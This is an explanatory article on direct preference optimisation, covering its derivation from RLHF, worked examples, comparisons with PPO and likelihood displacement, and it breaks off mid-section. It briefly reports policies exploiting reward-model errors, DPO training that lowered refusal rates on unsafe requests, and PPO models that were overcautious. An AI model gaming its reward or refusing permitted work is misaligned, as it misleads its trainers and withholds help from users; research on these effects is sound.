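# Direct preference optimisation, its single-step variants, and training on three ranked responses

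## Preference data and the models behind it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies had used to train assistants such as ChatGPT to give answers that people like.

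Many variants followed. Some train on three or more ranked responses per prompt, since many datasets contain more than two and a method that works on pairs may leave the rest unused. The extra responses are meant to produce a model better aligned with what people want. The evidence for this is hard to interpret because experiments that change the number of responses usually change something else too, often the starting model or the number of training stages.

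### The probability of a whole response

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead. For a prompt x and a response y of n tokens:

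log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the policy, the language model under training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09, the product of the three, and a log-probability of about −2.4. Each further token adds a negative number or zero to the log-probability, so long responses have lower log-probabilities than short ones of the same quality. At a probability of 0.5 per token, a response of 300 tokens has a log-probability of about −208. Several DPO variants exist mainly to deal with this effect of length.

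Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on examples of good responses. It is necessary because a pre-trained model has learnt only to continue text. Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that such a model, if asked to summarise an article, will probably write more of the article. Developers therefore collect prompts x with suitable responses y and adjust the model's parameters to maximise the log-probability log π(y | x) across the collection. Only the response tokens count towards the loss.

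Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, but its data contain nothing to compare those answers with. Comparisons are often cheaper to collect, because a person who could not write an expert answer can frequently say which of two answers is better.

### Fine-tuning, reward model, reinforcement learning

RLHF usually has three stages, the first of which is supervised fine-tuning. In the second, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, ask human labellers which one they prefer, and train a reward model on the labels. The reward model is a separate network, typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with an added layer that outputs a single number, the score of a response.

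A label records which response won but not by how much, so fitting scores to labels requires an assumption about how scores turn into wins. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that y₁ beats y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A score gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

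The model's predictions depend only on the difference between two responses' scores. Scores of 11 and 10 predict the same 73% preference as scores of 1 and 0, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. The derivation of DPO depends on this property, because a term that is infeasible to compute is the same for both responses and cancels out. The model also imposes restrictions that human labellers may not follow. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. The model also cannot represent circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

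To train the reward model, developers minimise the loss −log σ(gap), where the gap is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 when the gap is 1 and 1.31 when it is −1.

In the third stage the policy generates its own responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. The objective is to maximise

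average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over prompts from the dataset and responses from the policy. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the reference, and β sets the price of moving. In practice developers subtract β · (log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)) from the score of each response. Suppose the policy gives a response a log-probability of −200 where the reference gives −210, and β is 0.1. The penalty is then 1, and a score of 3 counts as 2.

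The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on. A policy that drifts too far can get high scores for poor text, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

This process takes a lot of computation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common algorithm for the third stage, requires building four language models by Xiao and Zhu's count: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. The policy also has to generate new responses throughout training. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute the interest in DPO to these computational demands and to the instability of the reinforcement learning stage. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a reward model or a value model, though it keeps the reference model.

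### Four scored responses, several kinds of training record

Much of the research on DPO variants uses one dataset, UltraFeedback. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public collections. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Pythia-12B and Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, and this produced 255,864 responses in total. GPT-4 then rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with all four responses to a prompt shown together to keep the ratings consistent. In a separate query for each response, GPT-4 also wrote a critique and gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

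The preferences in UltraFeedback are GPT-4's. To compare them with human preferences, Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from three sets of test prompts. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among win, tie and loss. The students agreed with each other slightly less often, between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 can therefore stand in for a student about as well as another student can, but any single label is still very noisy. The dataset is also of little use for safety, because its makers did not set out to include safety-related conversations.

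One of their examples is the prompt "what's the general consensus best time to take vitamin D supplements". The ratings for instruction-following were these:

| Model that wrote the response | Rating | GPT-4's reason, in short |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 5 | Covers the goal comprehensively |
| UltraLM-13B | 5 | Fully in line with the request |
| GPT-4 | 4 | Could say more about what affects the timing |
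| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 3 | Lacks detail, omits relevant factors |

Ties like the one at the top are a typical problem with such data. The four responses to each prompt form six pairs, which would make 383,802 pairs over the whole dataset. Cui and colleagues trained their reward model on 340,025, or 5.3 per prompt, probably because tied pairs have no winner.

Suppose for illustration that the overall scores follow the same order and that LLaMA2-70B-Chat leads UltraLM-13B by less than half a point. Researchers can turn this one prompt into quite different training records:

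| Record | Content for the vitamin D prompt |
|---|---|
| One pair, best against worst | LLaMA2 over Falcon |
| One pair, best against a random other | LLaMA2 over UltraLM, GPT-4 or Falcon |
| All six pairs | LLaMA2 over UltraLM, GPT-4 and Falcon; UltraLM over GPT-4 and Falcon; GPT-4 over Falcon |
| Full ranking | LLaMA2, then UltraLM, then GPT-4, then Falcon |
| Triple | Gold: LLaMA2; preferred: GPT-4; rejected: Falcon |

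In its experiments on subsets of the data, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and a random lower-scoring response as the rejected one. It also compared subsets of 10,000 prompts with responses from stronger, middling and weaker models. The results suggest that GPT-4's choice of preferred response matters more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses.

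With all six pairs from four responses, the simplest loss is the average of the six Bradley–Terry losses. Xiao and Zhu extend reward modelling from pairs to lists this way. A full ranking contains the same order but allows a different loss, based on the Plackett–Luce model. This model treats the ranking as a series of choices: the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two.

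The triple comes from *Triple Preference Optimization* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024). The method, TPO, trains the model to imitate the best ("gold") response and to favour the preferred response over the rejected one. Saeidi and colleagues required a gap of 0.5 points between the three responses, which is why the example above excludes UltraLM's answer. This requirement reduced the dataset from about 60,000 prompts to 40,000. It changed the content of the data as well as the format, because it removed prompts whose answers GPT-4 scored similarly. A fair test of the triple must therefore use the same filtered prompts for the competing methods, as Saeidi and colleagues did in their experiments on UltraFeedback.

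The best-against-worst pair is selected from four generated and scored responses, but only the two selected responses enter the loss. A gain from "more responses per prompt" can therefore come from having a larger pool to choose from, even though the loss still uses pairs.

UltraFeedback is old for this field but still used. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) trains Qwen3 models on it, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses its original pairs as the baseline for newer ways of selecting pairs.

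### Two meanings of "single-step"

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as "a single stage policy learning approach", meaning that one round of training on preferences replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning. That round normally starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, not from a raw pre-trained model. Where no fine-tuned model is available, they first fine-tune one on the preferred responses.

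Saeidi and colleagues use "single step" in a stricter sense. They count DPO as multi-step because fine-tuning comes first, whereas TPO can start from the pre-trained model and train in one stage, where imitating the gold response replaces separate fine-tuning. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) is also meant to train in one stage. It adds a preference term to the fine-tuning loss and trains on both together, without a reference model.

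Here, a single-step method is one that trains the policy directly on preference data, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. DPO, ORPO and TPO are all single-step. A one-stage method also drops the separate fine-tuning. Whether a method is one-stage depends more on how someone uses the loss than on the loss itself. For example, Saeidi and colleagues also ran TPO on models that had already had instruction training, and those runs were not one-stage in any useful sense.

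The difference matters because fine-tuning itself has a large effect. Saeidi and colleagues held DPO's preference data at 10,000 pairs and changed only the number of gold responses used in the fine-tuning before it. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, DPO scored 36.7% after fine-tuning on 10,000 gold responses, 49.8% after 20,000 and 46.8% after 40,000. TPO, trained in one stage on 10,000 triples, scored 52.2%.

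TPO's lead over DPO was therefore 15.5 points or 2.4 points, depending on the fine-tuning stage, which is not part of DPO's loss. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, DPO scored 6.1 to TPO's 6.7 with the smaller fine-tuning set, but 7.1 to TPO's 6.7 with the set of 20,000. This doesn't show that DPO is the better method, since the stronger DPO run had twice as many gold responses to learn from. Comparing a one-stage method with DPO tests the whole training recipe, so readers who take "single-step" to mean the same thing for both will credit the loss, or the third response, with an effect that may come from fine-tuning.

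### The tests that recur

Five benchmarks appear often in this literature. The details below for the first four are from Saeidi and colleagues' evaluation, and other studies vary them slightly.

- GSM8K consists of 1,319 mathematics word problems, scored by the share of correct final answers.
- MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions across more than 50 subjects, also scored by accuracy.
- MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10.
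- Arena-Hard has 500 technical problem-solving queries, on which an LLM judge (a language model that decides which of two responses is better) compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4.
- AlpacaEval, in the original form that Cui and colleagues used, reports how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to that of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

GSM8K and MMLU have answer keys and mostly show whether preference training has helped or damaged reasoning and knowledge. An LLM judge scores the other three, so its preferences and biases affect the results.

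All five benchmarks are old for 2026. GSM8K, MMLU, MT-Bench and the original AlpacaEval are largely saturated, meaning that current frontier models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Arena-Hard compares models against an opponent from March 2023. AlpacaEval scores were near the maximum from the start, as Cui and colleagues already listed LLaMA2-70B-Chat with a win rate of 92.7%.

These tests appear here because the studies used them, mostly on much smaller models, whose scores on some of the tests can still improve. In the runs of Saeidi and colleagues with 10,000 training examples, GSM8K scores ranged from 27.7% to 52.2%. MT-Bench was less informative even at that scale. When the same researchers compared methods on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, every method scored between 7.7 and 8.2 out of 10, and the model had scored 8.1 before any preference training.

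## How DPO learns from pairs

DPO removes the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. For any reward function, a formula gives the policy that maximises this stage's objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives, for any policy, a reward function that would make the policy optimal. A loss designed for training reward models can therefore train a policy directly.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

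With the KL divergence written out, the RLHF objective for a single prompt x is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The policy that maximises it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible response. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

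Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work on reinforcement learning and gave a short proof. Solving the formula for r and substituting the answer into the objective turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best choice is π = π*.

Suppose only three responses are possible and β is 1:

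| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Z is the sum of the fourth column, 3.78. With β = 0.1, B would get more than 99.9% of the probability, because a smaller β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference.

This step assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states that the solution is exact when the search covers all possible policies. A real network can only approximate it, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. The reference model must also give every response a nonzero probability, because a response that starts at zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

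The formula is no use for computing π* directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. But the formula can be rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

At this point the derivation needs the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it drops out. Writing y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one,

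P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( β log [π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

In the table, the log ratio of optimal to reference probability is 0.67 for B and −0.33 for A. The difference is 1, the same as the difference between their rewards. If people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the equation doesn't describe the labels.

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy under training and adjusts that policy to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is

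−log σ( β [log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)] − β [log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)] )

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward, β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], in place of a separate network's score. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the substitution does not restrict which preferences the method can express, because every reward function differs from one of this form only by a constant for each prompt. They also derived a Plackett–Luce version for rankings of any length, in which Z(x) cancels for the same reason, but ran no experiments with it.

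### A worked pair, and what the gradient does

Suppose the policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −45, while the reference gives them −42 and −44. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward of the preferred response is 0.1 × (−40 + 42) = 0.2, and that of the rejected response is 0.1 × (−45 + 44) = −0.1. The margin between them is 0.3, so the modelled probability that the preferred response wins is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554.

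Training changes the policy's parameters by following the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

−β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. A training step moves in the opposite direction to the gradient, so it pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1. It is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round and small when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The table keeps the same reference values and changes only the policy:

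| Policy's log-probabilities (preferred, rejected) | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −42, −44 (start of training) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −40, −45 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| −44, −43 | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| −45, −50 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |

Every pair starts with a margin of zero because the policy begins as a copy of the reference. When β is 0.1, the weight then changes slowly, and the gap between the two log-probabilities has to widen by about 29 before the weight falls to 0.05. In the last row, both responses have become less probable than at the start, but the loss is the same as in the worked example because it depends only on how much this gap has changed. The preferred response's probability can therefore fall during successful training.

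The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method that raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with neither the weight nor a reference model. On the summarisation task, it produced text that was mostly the word "when" repeated dozens of times. Without a weight that shrinks, training keeps lowering the rejected response's probability long after the pair is in the right order.

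A DPO training step resembles ordinary supervised learning. The program computes the log-probabilities of two fixed responses under the policy and the reference, then the loss, then the update. Because the reference is frozen, the program can compute its log-probabilities once, before training starts. The 2023 experiments used batches of 64 and β = 0.1, except for summarisation, where β was 0.5.

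### Where the equivalence with RLHF breaks down

The algebra shows that RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution, but they may reach different policies when trained on a limited set of pairs.

The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, which are a few of those possible for each prompt, so minimising it can move probability to responses that nobody judged. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, gave an example with three responses and a single label, which prefers the first to the second. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero. A policy that gives the first 0.1, the second zero and the third 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because the KL penalty rules out any response with zero probability under the reference policy.

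The example is a little unfair to DPO because it relies on that zero. Rafailov and colleagues' proof excludes such cases, and a language model gives practically every response a tiny probability. If the zero were a small positive number, a reward model trained on the same label could also give the third response any score. In practice, PPO, unlike DPO, generates responses during training, so the KL penalty applies directly if the policy drifts towards the third response. Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. One response that was missing from the comparisons rose in probability from 0.11 to 0.23 under DPO. The reward model overrated missing responses too, but the penalty kept PPO from exploiting the error.

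Limits on what the networks can represent are another source of differences. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method wins with unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy reach the optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better |
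| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | No | Depends on the models; equal if the two model classes match exactly |

Shi and colleagues found a case where RLHF has an advantage over DPO when data is limited. Suppose the true reward depends on only k of d features, and there are n labelled pairs. DPO's estimation error is then at least of order d/n, while a suitable reward-learning method can reduce it to about k log d / n. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, that is roughly a fourteenfold difference, ignoring constants. However, the reward-learning method must favour sparse solutions, and ordinary reward-model training has no term that does this, so the result doesn't show that RLHF usually gains this advantage in practice.

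Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that DPO measures improvement over the reference model, which is different from ranking the two responses correctly. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −40. If training moves these to −46 and −41, then with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.5 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474, yet the policy is still about 150 times more likely to produce the rejected response.

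Yang and colleagues' conclusion that DPO and RLHF have different objectives whenever the reference is this bad seems too strong. If the true reward gap is 0.5, the optimal RLHF policy also has a log-probability gap of −5 and so favours the rejected response, as they acknowledge. With enough labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO would settle at the same gap. They are still right that a low DPO loss is poor evidence that a model now prefers the better answer.

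### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task where they could measure the true reward, using a sentiment classifier. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb film reviews, gave it the first two to eight tokens of a review, and asked for a positive continuation. For each of 25,000 openings, they generated four continuations and turned them into six preference pairs.

They did 22 training runs across the competing methods, mostly varying how strongly each run held the policy to its reference, and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. Reward alone would have been an unfair measure, since a policy can increase it by moving far from the reference. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that had access to the classifier's own scores.

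The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using an existing set of human preferences and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most probable token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. PPO's results got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO's were less affected. The same two models then summarised news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO won 36% of comparisons against the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

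For dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, which has 170,000 conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the preferred answers in the test set. The experiment gives little evidence about PPO, because the researchers found no setting in which a publicly available PPO model improved on the base Pythia model. As a rough substitute, they generated 128 answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this method or better.

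Most of these results rest on GPT-4's judgement, so the researchers checked it against 25 volunteers, mainly Stanford students. Volunteers and GPT-4 compared summaries from three models with summaries from PPO at temperature 0. The researchers gave GPT-4 two prompts, one of which included concision as a criterion.

| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Wins, GPT-4 with simple prompt | Wins, GPT-4 with concise prompt | Wins, human judges |
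|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned model, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

On the DPO comparisons, GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed with a human judge 67% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 65% of the time. This supports using GPT-4 as a stand-in for human judges. But whether GPT-4 rated DPO above or below PPO depended on the prompt. The researchers used the concise prompt for the main results because it came closer to the human figures. The human result is not very precise, because it is based on 272 judgements of about 150 pairs of summaries.

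GPT-4 also made plain mistakes when judging responses. For the dialogue prompt "what is 7 plus 2", the DPO model answered nine, then added a rambling explanation of an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's preferred answer was 11, and GPT-4 chose it as the accurate one.

### Later comparisons with reinforcement learning

When Xu and colleagues tuned PPO more carefully, with large batches and a reference model that slowly followed the policy, it outperformed DPO in all their tests, from dialogue to competitive programming. Earlier results in which DPO beat PPO were therefore probably due in part to weak PPO baselines.

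*Unpacking DPO and PPO* measured a much smaller difference. It compared the methods on five preference datasets, starting both from the same 13-billion-parameter model. PPO's average over 11 benchmarks was 0.7 points higher. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point advantage in safety came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 datasets in the study.

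DPO in its original form is offline, meaning it trains on responses collected beforehand, whereas PPO is online and learns from responses the current policy has just generated. DPO can also be run online if something can label new pairs as they appear.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both forms on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simplified relative of PPO that generates a group of responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. They trained one set of models on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and another on ordinary user requests, where a reward model picked the best and worst response for each DPO pair. The table shows accuracy on Math500 for the mathematics models and scores given by GPT-4o for the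 others. The AlpacaEval figures come from a newer version that corrects for answer length.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new generator every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO are about equal, and offline DPO is well behind both. Even the offline responses came from the starting model, so the difference comes from how recent the responses were. The gap on user requests may be somewhat exaggerated, because offline DPO reused the same pairs on every pass through the data while the other methods trained on new responses. Those runs used only 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes. The study also used only one starting model.

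*Humanline* (2025) cites an earlier result in the opposite direction that fits this explanation. When PPO was restricted to a fixed set of responses, it did about as well as offline DPO. *Humanline* also summarises the literature as showing that online training closes much of DPO's gap with PPO, but not all of it, which is slightly less favourable to online DPO than Lanchantin and colleagues' results.

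*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that DPO did better with repeated rounds of new responses than with a fixed set. Label quality may be part of the reason, since a separately trained preference model judged newly generated responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did in the paper's tests. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that even methods with regularly refreshed batches are limited by the quality of their preference data, whereas online reinforcement learning can keep exploring. Lanchantin and colleagues' results only partly support this, since DPO with a new generator every 10 steps came close to fully online training on two of the three tests above.

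Reinforcement learning doesn't always outperform DPO, either. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, reports that PPO with the developers' own reward model brought no improvement over DPO. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) found DPO much more repeatable than PPO. It compared the direction in which training for helpfulness shifted a model's parameters across three random seeds. The average similarity was 0.999 for DPO and 0.257 for PPO, where 1 means the same direction. The PPO models balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better but tended to be overcautious.

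### Why DPO became the usual baseline

Lower training cost is the most obvious reason to use DPO. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts PPO's training cost at four to eight times DPO's, and recommends DPO when researchers need a simple baseline and have good, varied preference data. Online DPO loses part of this advantage because it has to generate responses during training and needs a reward model or an answer checker to label them. When it uses a reward model, it is no longer a single-step method in the sense used here.

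Offline DPO is also convenient for experiments. Two research groups can download the same pairs and starting model, change one term in the loss, and compare results without matching a reward model or generation procedure. Model developers have also used the method, so improvements to it have practical value.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as trading robustness for simplicity. Wrong labels can distort the policy, so practitioners usually apply DPO to models that are already fairly well aligned and use carefully cleaned datasets. Offline DPO on a fixed dataset is a reproducible baseline that takes little compute, but it was the weakest form of DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison, which matters when a new method is reported to beat it.

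## Measured weaknesses of training on pairs

The DPO loss depends only on how much training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses, so it is unaffected by how probable either response is by itself, how much better the winner is, or any other response to the prompt. Experiments have found problems that result from this, as well as a tendency towards longer answers, which has a less direct cause. For most of these problems, researchers have proposed a remedy that still trains on pairs.

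### Preferred responses can become less likely

In the worked pair above, the preferred response had a log-probability of −42 under the reference and −40 under the policy. The rejected response had −44 and −45, and the loss was 0.554. Suppose further training lowers the policy's log-probabilities to −50 for the preferred response and −60 for the rejected one. The margin rises to 0.1 × (−8 + 16) = 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.371, even though the preferred response is now e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely than before. The probability removed from these two responses has to go to others, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

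Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They tested it by running DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The models had already been fine-tuned for one pass on the preferred tokens. The table gives averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

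| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability, before and after its largest fall | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85, 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65, 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99, 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98, 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

In the third row, the probability moved to another spelling of the same answer, which is harmless. In the other rows, some of it moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

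This happens because a language model scores each token by how well the token's vector lines up with the model's internal state, and a DPO step moves that state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction cancels most of their shared meaning, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token. The scores of tokens whose vectors point in that direction rise the most.

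For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity) score. It adds up the model's internal states over the tokens of each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They then trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. In every model, higher-scoring sets always led to larger falls in the preferred responses' log-probabilities, while the lowest-scoring pairs made the preferred responses more likely.

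Displacement therefore depends on the data, which counts against the stronger claim, summarised in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), that DPO inevitably lowers the preferred response's probability. The argument is that the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the reference model's own responses equals minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. But the preferred responses in a dataset are selected, so their average can still be positive.

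The most serious result is that training a model with DPO to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse fewer of them. Razin and colleagues took unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse them, and had the model they were about to train write two answers to each. They ranked refusals above other answers. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Both models already refused most requests before training, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals. A reward model then chose which refusal to prefer, which is much like preferring "No" to "Never".

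This dataset is unfavourable for DPO. When the pairs instead used answers from a varied set of models and labels from people, preferred responses gained probability and refusal rates did not fall. Keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores also prevented refusal rates from falling, as did adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the added term did.

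Another remedy, DPO-Positive, comes from Pal and colleagues (2024). It subtracts a penalty from DPO's margin:

βλ · max(0, log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_w | x))

The penalty applies only when the preferred response is less likely under the model being trained than under the reference. In the example, the preferred response's log-probability has dropped from −42 to −50, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 0.8. That cancels the margin and returns the loss to its starting value of 0.693. Pal and colleagues blamed displacement on pairs that differ in only a few tokens. Razin and colleagues tested that explanation on UltraFeedback and found that the number of edits separating two responses did not predict which pairs caused displacement.

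Researchers still disagree about the causes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four possibilities: similarity between the responses in a pair, the initial fine-tuned model, limited model capacity, and a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down the rejected response concentrates probability on the output that was already most likely. These explanations can all be partly right.

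*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason why the loss permits displacement. The DPO loss can also be derived from a version of the RLHF objective that penalises moving away from the reference policy only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any in it, the optimal policy for that version gives every response in the dataset at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. The paper's alternative loss, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio of policy to reference probability, so β doubles for a response that has become half as likely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed less displacement when trained with SquaredPO than with DPO, and performed about as well.

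Preventing displacement does not guarantee a better model. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared plain DPO with two remedies: Cal-DPO, which adds a calibration term to keep preferred responses from becoming less likely, and DPO with a supervised fine-tuning term. Both scored about half as high as plain DPO on two measures of alignment. These terms need tuning, so one comparison does not rule them out. But the result fits Razin and colleagues' view that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following.

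Some reports of displacement also use the word loosely. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the preferred response's implicit reward under DPO rose and then fell to about +2, which means the response was still more likely than under the reference model. The rejected response's reward fell to −25, which accounted for nearly all of the margin of 27.

### The margin has no upper limit

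The loss for a pair, −log σ(margin), keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. This is reasonable when labels for the same pair sometimes disagree, because the occasional opposite label pulls the margin back, but when all the labels agree, nothing in the loss limits the margin.

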